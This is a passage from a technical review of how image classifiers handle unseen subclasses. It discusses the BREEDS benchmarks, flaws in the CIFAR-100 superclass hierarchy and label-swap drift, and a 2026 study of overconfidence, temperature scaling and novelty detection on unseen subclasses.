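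That average combines very different training conditions. The network trains on 40,000 images of four kinds of fish when one subclass is withheld, but on only 10,000 images of one kind when four are withheld. If that one kind is rays, the training data gives the network no way to distinguish features common to all fish from those specific to rays. Su and colleagues' experiment with a fixed number of images suggests that the number of training subclasses makes a large difference by itself, so the four error rates would have been more informative than their mean.

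The other small test used ICONS-50, a collection of 10,000 icons in 50 classes that Hendrycks and Dietterich gathered from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. They withheld 50 subclasses, such as ducks from the class "bird", and three types of network labelled 57.5 to 60.0% of the withheld icons correctly. They also withheld all of Microsoft's icons, which tests a new drawing style rather than a new subclass, and the same networks labelled 48.5 to 58.3% of those correctly.

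These accuracies are similar, but two methods helped much more with the new style than with unseen subclasses. Shake-Shake regularization, a training method that randomly varies how much each branch of a network contributes, raised one network's accuracy from 51.8 to 76.0% on the new style, but only from 60.0 to 63.6% on unseen subclasses. A network that processes the image at several scales beat a comparable one by 16.6 points on the new style and by less than a point on unseen subclasses. This is some of the earliest evidence that an unseen subclass and a changed appearance are different problems.

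Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that a lack of data doesn't explain the poor results on new styles, because the networks reached 97 to 98% when only one version of an icon was missing. But in that test the training set still contained other versions of the same icon, such as older Google footballs. This resembles the near-duplicate problem in CIFAR and makes 97 to 98% a generous baseline.

A different weakness of the ImageNet test is that its unseen subclasses are not a random sample. They are the ones ImageNet-1K left out, so they may be rarer or harder to recognize in general. Randomly dividing one dataset's subclasses into seen and unseen avoids this problem.

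### How BREEDS repairs the hierarchy

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds a set of tests on this principle. The name refers to training a classifier on some breeds of dog and testing it on others. The tests use only the 1,000-class ImageNet, so the training and later classes come from the same collection process.

ImageNet already comes with a hierarchy, because its classes are entries in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Santurkar and colleagues found it unsuitable for three reasons:

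- Some groups are abstract. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings", but they look nothing alike.
- The level of detail varies. The part of the hierarchy under "dog" is 25 times as large as the part under "cat", so two groups at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth.
- An entry can have several parents, which would give some images two correct labels.

Earlier researchers had grouped the ImageNet classes by running a clustering algorithm on WordNet, and their groups have all three problems. The "organism" group covers the entire animal kingdom, while "produce" covers fruit and vegetables. The "covering" and "commodity" groups share 49 classes. If a test withheld half of each group, the change would be mild for "produce" and very large for "organism".

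Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted entries that carry no visual information, such as "covering", and moved the classes below them elsewhere. They removed unnecessary levels and inserted empty ones where a group sat too close to the top, so that groups of similar breadth, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", are at the same depth. They also dropped ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. Every entry in the edited hierarchy has one parent.

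After that, a program can build the test:

1. The designer chooses a depth, and every group at that depth becomes a superclass.
2. The program draws the same number of subclasses at random for each superclass and leaves out superclasses that have too few.
3. It divides each superclass's subclasses at random into two equal halves, one for training (the "source") and one for testing (the "target").

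Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way. The numbers in the names are the numbers of superclasses.

| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Training subclasses per superclass | Later subclasses per superclass | Subclasses in total | Example of a superclass: training → later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | all objects | 10 | 10 | 260 | bird: king penguin, quail, … → albatross, goose, … |
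| Entity-30 | all objects, one level deeper | 4 | 4 | 240 | insect: lacewing, fly, … → leafhopper, dung beetle, … |
| Living-17 | living things | 2 | 2 | 68 | bear: sloth bear, American black bear → ice bear, brown bear |
| Non-living-26 | non-living things | 2 | 2 | 104 | hat: bearskin, bonnet → sombrero, cowboy hat |

The class overlap is 0 in all four tests. The same method can also make milder tests in which the training and later data share subclasses but in different proportions.

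### Can people do it?

A low score on unseen subclasses is weak evidence about a classifier if the subclasses within a superclass have little in common visually. To check for shared visual features, Santurkar and colleagues gave a version of the task to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 20 training images from each of two superclasses, in two unlabeled groups, and then sorted 12 new images into the groups. The new images came from the training subclasses in one condition and from the unseen subclasses in another.

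The workers were only slightly less accurate on the later subclasses than on the training subclasses, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the confidence interval. They also did better with the edited hierarchy than with groups taken directly from WordNet, which supports the editing. On the same two-way choice, the best network, a DenseNet-121, did better than the workers on the training subclasses but worse on the later ones.

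The comparison shows that the task is possible, but is less fair to the network than it seems, because many of the workers probably already knew the subclasses that were new to the network. Workers could still recognize 20 dogs with the word "dog" hidden, and most had seen papillons or Great Pyrenees before.

### What the networks lost and what retraining recovered

Santurkar and colleagues trained six convolutional networks, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to DenseNet-121, on the superclass labels. In most cases, accuracy was more than 30 points lower on the later subclasses than on the training subclasses. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

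| Task | Accuracy on training subclasses | Accuracy on later subclasses | Loss (points) | Later subclasses, after retraining the last layer | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.1 | 79.3% | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 77.6% | 69% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46.3 | 76.6% | 75% |

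The 95% intervals for accuracy on later subclasses extend 1.2 to 2.4 points on either side, so the losses are far larger than the sampling error. The order of the losses is harder to interpret. Entity-30 has narrower superclasses than Entity-13, which should make the change milder, but it also has more labels and fewer training subclasses for each. Santurkar and colleagues therefore warn against comparing accuracies across tasks.

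They also report that more accurate networks usually keep a larger fraction of their accuracy on later subclasses. This holds from AlexNet upward, but the gains at the upper end are small. Going from 18 layers to 50 raised accuracy on later subclasses by 1.0 point on Entity-13 and 1.2 points on Entity-30, and barely raised it on the other two tasks.

The last two columns come from a second experiment. A network's last layer uses the features computed by the earlier layers to choose a label. Santurkar and colleagues retrained only that layer, using labelled images of the later subclasses. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on every task, so the earlier layers must already have computed much of what separates, say, a sombrero from a kimono. The network had not learned to connect those features with "hat". Networks trained entirely on the later subclasses did better still, so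 the original network's earlier layers lacked some useful features.

After this retraining, the network has seen the subclasses, so the recovered accuracy measures the quality of its features rather than how well it classifies images from unseen subclasses. The figures are also slightly too high because Santurkar and colleagues tried 13 learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and kept the one with the highest test accuracy.

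### Methods designed for other kinds of damage

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether four training methods that make classifiers less sensitive to noise or small changes in an image also help with unseen subclasses. Random erasing blanks out part of each training image. Adversarial training adds tiny changes chosen to cause errors. A third method adds random noise, and a fourth repaints the images in artistic styles so that the network relies less on texture and more on shape.

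None of them helped much. With an 18-layer network on Entity-13, these were the accuracies:

| Training method | Training subclasses | Later subclasses | Later as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| Random erasing | 91.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| Adversarial, weaker setting | 89.2% | 61.1% | 68.5% |
| Random noise | 77.0% | 47.9% | 62.2% |
| Repainted images | 76.9% | 50.2% | 65.3% |

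Random erasing gained 1.3 points here, about the margin of error, and lost 0.7 points with a 34-layer network on the same task. Repainting did badly on all four tasks, which suggests that texture helps identify the superclass of a new subclass.

Santurkar and colleagues compare the methods mainly by relative accuracy, the ratio in the table's last column, because a method that changes accuracy on the training subclasses would otherwise be hard to judge. But this ratio can rise while the classifier gets worse. Adversarial training raised it from 67.7% to 68.5% even though accuracy fell for both groups of subclasses. Anyone choosing a classifier for unseen subclasses should look at the accuracy itself.

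Adversarial training had a clearer effect when the last layer was retrained afterward, at least in the larger network. With adversarial training, accuracy on Non-living-26 after retraining rose from 76.6% to 78.8% for ResNet-50 but fell from 73.5% to 72.4% for the 18-layer network.

These results are for convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier. Su and colleagues' 2026 diversity experiment shows that the problem persists, at least for networks that start from random weights.

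### Easier and harder divisions of the same superclass

The hierarchy makes it possible to control how closely the later subclasses resemble the training ones, even though class overlap is 0 either way. An easy division takes subclasses that share a parent below the superclass and splits them between the two halves. If the superclass is "mammal", for instance, both halves get some of the dog subclasses. A hard division puts the dogs in one half and the hoofed animals in the other.

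Santurkar and colleagues compared easy, random and hard divisions of subclasses into training and later sets. Accuracy on the training subclasses was about the same for all three, but accuracy on the later subclasses was considerably lower for the hard divisions. Retraining the last layer mostly removed the differences, so even in the hard case the networks had learned features that fit the new subclasses.

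A random draw can also produce an easy test by chance. The "carnivore" superclass of Entity-30 has three dog breeds and a ferret for training, and its four later subclasses are all dogs. A classifier that learned to label dogs as "carnivore" would do well there even if it could not recognize other carnivores. Two tests with the same overlap, superclasses and number of subclasses can therefore differ in difficulty, so designers should publish the class lists, as Santurkar and colleagues did.

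### Withholding a whole superclass

A designer can also withhold complete superclasses from training. The best-known example on CIFAR-100 is FC100, which Oreshkin, Rodríguez López and Lacoste introduced in *TADAM* (2018). It uses 12 superclasses (60 classes) for training, 4 (20 classes) for tuning and 4 (20 classes) for testing. This split is meant to minimize the information about test classes available during training, since closely related classes would reveal some of it.

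The split within each superclass from the previous section also has 60 training classes and 40 others, and in both designs the class overlap is 0 if only those others arrive later. For the fish in CIFAR-100, though, the two designs lead to very different tests:

| | Split within each superclass | Whole superclass withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fish in training | aquarium fish, flatfish, ray | none |
| Fish arriving later | shark, trout | aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark, trout |
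| Status of the shark | unseen subclass | unknown class |
| Correct label on the list | "fish" | none |
| Question about the shark | Does the classifier recognize it as a fish? | Does the system reject it, or learn it from a few examples? |

Accuracy is meaningless for a frozen classifier in the right-hand column, because every answer it can give is wrong. FC100 is a few-shot dataset, so the system receives a handful of labelled images of each new class, such as five images of each of five classes, and then sorts further images into those classes. The score measures how quickly the system can learn a new class, not whether it could already recognize a shark.

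Zero-shot learning is also easy to confuse with the superclass test. In both, the classifier gets no training images of the new class. In zero-shot learning, however, it usually gets a description of the class, such as a list of attributes or a representation of the class name, and has to produce the new label. In BREEDS, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, the labels stay the same and the classifier gets no description.

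When 40 of the 100 classes are withheld at random, ignoring the hierarchy, almost all of them have relatives in training, even if the designer meant to test the response to wholly unfamiliar classes. A withheld class has no relatives in training only if all five subclasses of its superclass are withheld. For a given superclass, the chance of this is (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or 0.9%. With 20 superclasses, only about one draw in six withholds a complete one.

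### Moving a class to another superclass

So far the hierarchy has stayed fixed while the images changed. Real drift occurs if the images stay fixed and a class moves to another superclass, because the correct label for the same picture changes.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, grouped classes into superclasses to build data for a classifier that keeps learning. In earlier artificial drift, apples might turn into cars, and they wanted a change that could happen in reality. Their example is a recommendation system with two superclasses, things a user likes and things they dislike. The classes of datasets such as CIFAR-10 serve as subclasses. A user may like airplanes and dislike automobiles this year, and feel the opposite next year.

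In their stable streams, the classes arrive one after another and alternate between the two superclasses. In the drifting streams, three or four classes keep their labels, then two consecutive classes switch labels, and so on for 30 batches. A classifier trained on a drifting stream has to retain the labels that stayed the same while updating those that changed.

Suppose a frozen classifier assigns one of two labels to images from ten equally common classes, with 90% accuracy on each class. If two classes switch to the other label, the classifier's right answers for them become wrong and its wrong answers become right, so its accuracy on them drops to 10%. Overall accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74%. The network's features are as good as before, and a monitor that checks only the images cannot detect the change.

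Labels can also be swapped within a superclass. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that monitors a deployed classifier and decides whether to recalibrate it, retrain it or take it out of service. The system learns to recognize different kinds of drift from artificial examples. For DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures of objects, an appendix describes creating drift by swapping labels within a group of related classes, such as vehicles or musical instruments, after a certain point in time.

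If "bus" and "bicycle" trade labels in this way, a classifier that predicts subclasses becomes wrong about both, while one that predicts superclasses is still right because both are vehicles. The trade is therefore real drift for the subclass labels but no drift for the superclass labels. Korycki and Krawczyk's switches do the reverse, since they change an airplane's superclass but not its subclass.

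It isn't clear which version Lamaakal and colleagues used. A later passage in the same appendix describes drawing the permutation for DomainNet from the whole label set, which could relabel a bus as a violin. That is a much cruder change, and most of the new labels would also change the superclass. Anyone who wants to reuse the design would have to settle this first.

### Where the CIFAR-100 hierarchy goes wrong

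The score on an unseen subclass can only be as good as the rule that says which superclass it belongs to. In CIFAR-100, the rule is often arbitrary. Two of the 20 superclasses are called "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2":

- "Vehicles 1" contains the bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck and train.
- "Vehicles 2" contains the lawn mower, rocket, streetcar, tank and tractor.

Suppose the streetcar is an unseen subclass. It looks most like a bus or a train, so a classifier that has learned well from its training images will probably answer "vehicles 1". This counts as an error because the dataset groups streetcars with rockets and lawn mowers, which the classifier could not have learned from the images.

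The arbitrary boundary hardly affects accuracy on training classes, because a network can memorize which five vehicles go with which label. It lowers accuracy on unseen subclasses much more, which makes the gap between the two too wide. The 59.7% error that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured includes mistakes of this kind, though their average over all 20 superclasses doesn't show how many.

A designer can merge the two vehicle superclasses without retraining by adding their probabilities and counting them as one label. If a streetcar gets 0.40 for "vehicles 1", 0.35 for "vehicles 2" and 0.25 for "large man-made outdoor things", merging changes the prediction from wrong with a confidence of 0.40 to right with a confidence of 0.75. Merging therefore affects calibration as well as accuracy. It also leaves 19 superclasses, one of which is twice as large as the others.

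The mammal groups are harder to fix. CIFAR-100 sorts mammals by size, diet and habitat into "small mammals", "medium-sized mammals", "large carnivores", "large omnivores and herbivores" and "aquatic mammals". A 32-by-32-pixel photograph gives little idea of an animal's size, because a mouse and an elephant can both fill the frame. The beaver is classed as an aquatic mammal, but a classifier trained on dolphins, seals and whales could reasonably put it with the small or medium-sized mammals. Bears are classed as "large carnivores", although most also eat plants.

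The classes in other groups are related in meaning but don't look alike. "Household electrical devices" consists of the clock, keyboard, lamp, telephone and television, and someone who had seen only clocks and keyboards would have no visual reason to group lamps with them. The five kinds of tree, by contrast, look fairly similar. A low score on unseen lamps therefore means something different from a low score on unseen oaks, so evaluators should report accuracy separately for each superclass.

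BREEDS has fewer of these problems, but its published class lists still contain some. In Entity-30, the training subclasses of "fruit" are strawberry, pineapple, jackfruit and Granny Smith apple, and the later ones are buckeye, acorn, corn and ear (of corn). All eight are fruits in the botanical sense, but so are zucchini and cucumber, which are among the training subclasses of "vegetable". The labels therefore follow botanical usage in one group and culinary usage in the other, and a network that calls corn a vegetable is marked wrong for an answer most people would accept. The "footwear" group includes the maillot, a swimsuit, probably because the word can also mean a dancer's tights.

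### The biological alternative

Biological classification is an existing hierarchy that test designers can use. Researchers have made image datasets from iNaturalist, a website where people upload photographs of plants, animals and fungi and identify the species. These datasets are also used to test calibration on unseen subclasses. Each species belongs to one genus, each genus to one family, and so on through order, class and phylum to kingdom. Groups at the same rank therefore can't overlap as they can in WordNet, and there is no "beetles 1" and "beetles 2". The designer can make the test narrower or broader by choosing a rank, for example by withholding some species of each genus or some families of each order.

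Biological taxonomy has some of WordNet's faults in a different form. Groups at the same rank can differ greatly in breadth, since one family can have thousands of species and another just one. Biologists also group organisms by descent rather than appearance. A whale's body resembles a shark's more than a bat's, but the whale and the bat are both mammals. A classifier trained on bats, horses and mice therefore has little visual evidence that a whale is related to them.

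The biological labels also differ in what counts as a new subclass rather than a new appearance. In CIFAR-100, butterfly and caterpillar are separate subclasses of "insects", so withholding caterpillars creates an unseen subclass. In iNaturalist, a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes have the same species label. If the training photographs of a species show only adults and the later ones show caterpillars, the class overlap is 1 and only the appearance has changed, although the pictures may be just as unfamiliar to the classifier.

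Even this hierarchy changes. When taxonomists move a species to another genus after a genetic study, the correct genus label changes for every photograph of that species, while the family label usually stays the same. This is real drift of the kind Korycki and Krawczyk had to simulate, and a classifier trained on the old labels will keep predicting the old genus.

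## How much accuracy is lost on unseen subclasses, and does confidence fall with it?

Santurkar and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 was 29 to 46 points less accurate on unseen subclasses, but they did not measure its confidence. The loss would do less harm if confidence fell by the same amount, because an operator could then pass the doubtful images to a person. Su and colleagues tested this in a preprint from August 2026 and found that, in their main experiments, confidence fell, but always by less than half as much as accuracy.

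### Five benchmarks and three gaps

Su and colleagues built five benchmarks from three image collections:

| Benchmark | Superclasses | Training subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Test images (training / unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 | 3,872 | 7,179 / 7,500 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 1,700 / 1,700 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 52 | 52 | 2,600 / 2,600 |
| iNat-25 | 25 | 3,427 | 3,427 | about 34,000 each |
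| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 6,000 / 4,000 |

ImageNet-25 uses the 25 broad types that Hendrycks and Dietterich picked by hand. Living-17 and Non-living-26 are BREEDS tasks. iNat-25 comes from iNaturalist. Its superclasses are biological orders, and half the species in each order are unseen.

They trained five kinds of network from random weights to predict the superclass: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network from 2022) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches). CIFAR-100 images are tiny, so they trained only AlexNet and ResNet-18 on that benchmark, for a total of 22 combinations of network and benchmark. The four-way split described earlier kept the unseen subclasses out of training and model selection.

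Each combination has three gaps between training subclasses and unseen ones, in percentage points:

$$\Delta_{acc} = acc_{seen} - acc_{unseen}$$

$$\Delta_{conf} = conf_{seen} - conf_{unseen}$$

$$\Delta_{cal} = ECE_{unseen} - ECE_{seen}$$

The order is reversed for ECE because a higher ECE is worse. These are some of the results:

| Network and benchmark | Accuracy, training → unseen | Confidence, training → unseen | ECE, training → unseen |
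|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, Non-living-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| ResNet-50, iNat-25 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

On unseen subclasses of CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 39.9 points, but its confidence fell by only 12.4. Its average confidence on these subclasses was 33.7 points above its accuracy, almost equal to its expected calibration error (ECE) of 33.8, so nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. This was true for all 22 combinations, so the calibration gap is close to the accuracy gap minus the confidence gap.

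Accuracy fell much less on iNaturalist, by 12.6 points for ResNet-50 and by 7 to 13 points across the five networks. One likely reason is that each order has about 137 training species on average, so an unseen species often has a close relative in the training set. Calibration on unseen species was still nearly as poor as on ImageNet-25, with an ECE of 19.3 compared with 21.7. The ECE gap between seen and unseen species was smaller on iNaturalist partly because the network was already badly calibrated on the species it had trained on.

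Newer architectures did not help. The vision transformer had the largest calibration gap on ImageNet-25 (25.4 points) and Living-17 (28.0). Su and colleagues say it also had the largest gap on Non-living-26, but in their table ConvNeXt-T's is slightly larger (24.8 against 24.5). The transformer was also the least accurate network on the unseen subclasses of all three benchmarks. Vision transformers usually need a lot of training data, so these results are weak evidence about the pretrained ones that people normally use.

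### Could bad labels explain the gap?

In ImageNet-25, as in Hendrycks and Dietterich's original test, only the unseen subclasses come from outside ImageNet-1K. If their images have more labelling mistakes, that could produce this pattern. For example, if 10% of the unseen images had the wrong superclass label, measured accuracy would fall by up to 10 points, while confidence would stay the same because the network's output doesn't depend on the label. Blurred or cluttered images could also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to novelty.

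The BREEDS tasks are a good check on whether poor labels cause the overconfidence, since they divide the subclasses of ImageNet-1K at random. ResNet-50 had calibration gaps of 23.1 and 22.1 points on these tasks, larger than its 19.2-point gap on ImageNet-25. Poor labels therefore can't be the main cause, though they may add to the overconfidence on ImageNet-25.

A more serious limit is that these are single runs on one split of each benchmark into training and unseen subclasses. Su and colleagues report that the calibration gaps had the same sign and similar sizes with a second random seed, but they don't give the numbers. We don't know how much the CIFAR-100 result would change if a different 40 classes were held out. Another split is unlikely to reverse a result that appears in all 22 combinations, but differences of a point or two between rows mean very little.

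### Errors become harder to find

Confidence also became worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones on unseen subclasses. This makes overconfidence harder to correct, because raising the threshold for accepting a prediction helps only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, the AUROC for failure detection was 0.931 on training subclasses and 0.783 on unseen ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.894 to 0.733, and on iNat-25 from 0.895 to 0.846.

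Su and colleagues also report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions that the operator accepts, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among those. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The four images from the first section, ordered from highest to lowest confidence, are an automobile (correct), a deer (wrong), a ship (correct) and a cat (wrong). Accepting the first one, two, three and four gives error rates of 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which average to an AURC of about 0.33.

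On ImageNet-25, AURC rose from 0.011 to 0.196, an 18-fold increase. That figure exaggerates the damage to the ranking, because AURC also rises when there are simply more errors. A classifier with error rate r that ranked its errors perfectly would have an AURC of

$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

At an error rate of 39.3%, the value would be 0.090 even if every wrong prediction had lower confidence than every correct one. That is nearly half of the 0.196. The rest comes from wrong predictions that have higher confidence than correct ones.

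### Unseen subclasses against damaged images

Researchers already knew that networks become overconfident when test images differ from training images. To find out whether unseen subclasses are a special case, Su and colleagues compared them with image corruptions such as noise and blur. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severity levels, to the test images of the training subclasses. The clean and corrupted images were the same photographs with the same labels, so the two sets did not differ in content.

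The confidence drops caused by corruptions and by unseen subclasses should be compared at the same accuracy loss, because a corruption that ruins most predictions will probably lower confidence more than one that ruins a few. Su and colleagues interpolated between severity levels to match the losses. For example, fog might lower accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 10 at one level, and by 40 and 26 at the next. If unseen subclasses lower accuracy by 30 points, the matching point is halfway between the two levels, where fog lowers confidence by 18 points.

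They averaged over every corruption that could reach the required loss:

| Benchmark (ResNet-50) | Matching corruptions, out of 15 | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNat-25 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Mean | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

For the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but only 9.9 on unseen subclasses. It fell less on unseen subclasses in all four benchmarks, which makes this one of the paper's better-supported results. The iNaturalist result is the weakest, because most corruptions reduced accuracy too much even at their lowest severity, leaving only three to compare. The comparison also covers just one architecture.

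On ImageNet-25, matched corruptions lowered accuracy by about 30 points and confidence by 18.6, so the network became more overconfident by 11 or 12 points. The problem is worse on unseen subclasses, but Su and colleagues' conclusion that it does not appear under matched corruption is too strong.

### Rescaling the confidence

The cheapest remedy is to correct the confidence after training. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the conversion:

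$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

With logits of 3 for "vehicle" and 1 for "animal", the confidence is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2, but the prediction stays the same. Vector scaling is more flexible because each label gets its own multiplier and offset, so with 25 superclasses it has 50 numbers to fit instead of one.

Su and colleagues fitted both on held-back images of the training subclasses, as a developer would have to do before any unseen subclass arrived. These are the ECE values for ResNet-50:

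| Benchmark | Training: before | Training: temperature | Training: vector | Unseen: before | Unseen: temperature | Unseen: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Non-living-26 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNat-25 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on unseen subclasses by 18 to 57%, but it mainly corrected the subclasses that were already better calibrated. It helped most on iNat-25, where the network had been overconfident on seen and unseen subclasses alike. Vector scaling did better only on ImageNet-25, which has by far the largest training set, and was worse for both groups of subclasses on the other three benchmarks. Su and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the held-out images, which seems plausible because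 it has many more parameters to fit. Temperature scaling narrowed the calibration gap for all five architectures on these benchmarks, but a gap of 3.3 to 19.4 points remained in every case.

Training and unseen subclasses need different temperatures. The best values for training subclasses were between 1.2 and 1.7. As a diagnostic, Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature on the unseen test images using their true labels, which no developer could do in practice. The best values were then about 2 to 3 and lowered the ECE on unseen subclasses to between 2 and 5. But these temperatures made the network underconfident on training subclasses, raising the ECE there to about 10. To calibrate both groups, an operator would need to know which images show unseen subclasses and apply the higher temperature only to those.

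Even that would not fix the ranking, because rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged. If a misclassified deer has higher confidence than a correctly classified ship before rescaling, it still does afterward, and any threshold that accepts the ship also accepts the deer.

Su and colleagues state that temperature scaling always preserves the order of images by confidence, but this is guaranteed only with two labels. With three labels, take one image with logits of 20, 16 and 0 and another with logits of 20, 15 and 15. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.982 and 0.987, so the second image ranks higher. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.881 and 0.859, so the order reverses. There is little reason to expect such reordering to rank the errors lowest, because the temperature is a single number for the whole test set and contains no information about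 which predictions are wrong.

### Can a score pick out the unseen subclasses?

Since the right temperature depends on whether the subclass is unseen, Su and colleagues tried to detect this from the image. They took three scores that researchers designed for rejecting unknown classes:

- Confidence itself, where a low value should indicate an unfamiliar image.
- The energy score, −ln Σ exp(z), which uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. A high energy should indicate an unfamiliar image.
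- The Mahalanobis distance, which works on the features the network computes just before the logits. It measures how far an image lies from the nearest class average, relative to how widely the training features spread in that direction.

The positive cases for AUROC are now the images of unseen subclasses. For ResNet-50, confidence and energy reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 on the ImageNet benchmarks and 0.56 on iNat-25, which is better than chance but of little practical use. At a confidence threshold that flags 5% of images from training subclasses, only 12 to 16% of images from unseen subclasses were flagged on the ImageNet benchmarks, and 6% on iNat-25.

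The network makes more errors on unseen subclasses, so low confidence could have reached an AUROC of 0.72 just by detecting errors. To rule this out, Su and colleagues repeated the test using only images that the network had labelled correctly. The AUROC fell from 0.723 to 0.684 on ImageNet-25, and by no more than 0.04 on any benchmark. This suggests that confidence responds to novelty itself, but only weakly.

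The Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47 on the four benchmarks. Su and colleagues explain that training on superclass labels doesn't require a network to keep subclasses apart. If it learns to map rays and flatfish to the same "fish" region, a shark recognised as a fish will land there too. That would account for a value near 0.5, but not for unseen subclasses being slightly closer to the averages than training subclasses. With over 14,000 test images on ImageNet-25, the sampling error is about 0.005, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain a value of 0.453.

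### Finer labels and pretraining

Training on superclass labels may erase the distinctions between subclasses, but training on subclass labels instead made little difference when Su and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100 and the two BREEDS tasks. They trained networks to tell the training subclasses apart, froze the networks, and then fitted a new last layer for the superclasses. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy gap of 39.9 points either way, and its calibration gap went from 27.5 to 28.3 points. Across the twelve comparisons, the change in the calibration gap ranged from −5.4 to +3.0 points.

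Pretraining had a larger effect. For ImageNet-25 they took a ResNet-50 that had trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, froze it and fitted a new last layer:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 | Random starting weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence gap | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Calibration gap | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for unseen subclasses | 0.453 | 0.747 |

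The pretrained network lost almost as much accuracy, but its confidence fell further, which accounts for much of the improvement in calibration. Its features also separated unseen subclasses from training ones fairly well. The network had no labelled examples of the unseen subclasses, which are not among its 1,000 pretraining classes, but it did train on 617 classes beyond the 383 training subclasses. This extra variety is the more likely explanation, because finer labels alone did so little on the other benchmarks.

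Pretraining also almost removed the difference between unseen subclasses and corrupted images. For each point of accuracy lost, the network with random starting weights lost 0.37 points of confidence on unseen subclasses and 0.76 on corrupted images, while the pretrained network lost 0.52 and 0.56. (The 0.76 is higher than the 0.61 that the matched comparison implies, probably because the two calculations average over different corruptions.) Many developers start from pretrained networks, so the finding that confidence responds to corruption but hardly to new subclasses may not hold for them, although a calibration gap of 12.8 points is still large. Su and colleagues did not test vision-language models, which train on images with captions.

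### More subclasses in training

The averages hide very large differences between superclasses. The ECE on unseen dogs was 2.2, barely above the 1.4 on training breeds, while for big cats it rose from 2.1 to 80.6. Since accuracy on unseen big cats was 5.3%, the network's average confidence on them must have been about 86%. Another of the 25 superclasses is "cat", a plausible wrong answer for these images.

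Dogs have 117 training subclasses, while big cats have three. Across all 25 superclasses, overconfidence on unseen subclasses tended to be higher when there were fewer training subclasses (rank correlation −0.82). A regression also included accuracy on the training subclasses, in case some superclasses are harder in general. It found no effect of this accuracy, and the number of training subclasses remained a strong predictor of overconfidence.

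The number of training subclasses is much less useful for a single superclass. Fish, ungulates and vegetables all have 11, yet their ECE on unseen subclasses was 7.0, 19.8 and 27.5, respectively. Su and colleagues found that keeping only the better-covered half of the superclasses cut average overconfidence from 21.6 to 10.2 points. A developer could use the number as a rough guide to which labels need more checking.

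On ImageNet-25, superclasses with more subclasses also have more training images, so the correlation can't separate the two. The controlled experiment described earlier, with its fixed number of images per superclass, deals with this. The calibration gap shrank with every added subclass:

| Training subclasses per superclass | ECE, training subclasses | ECE, unseen subclasses | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
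| 1 | 1.9 | 32.5 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 25.8 | 22.6 |

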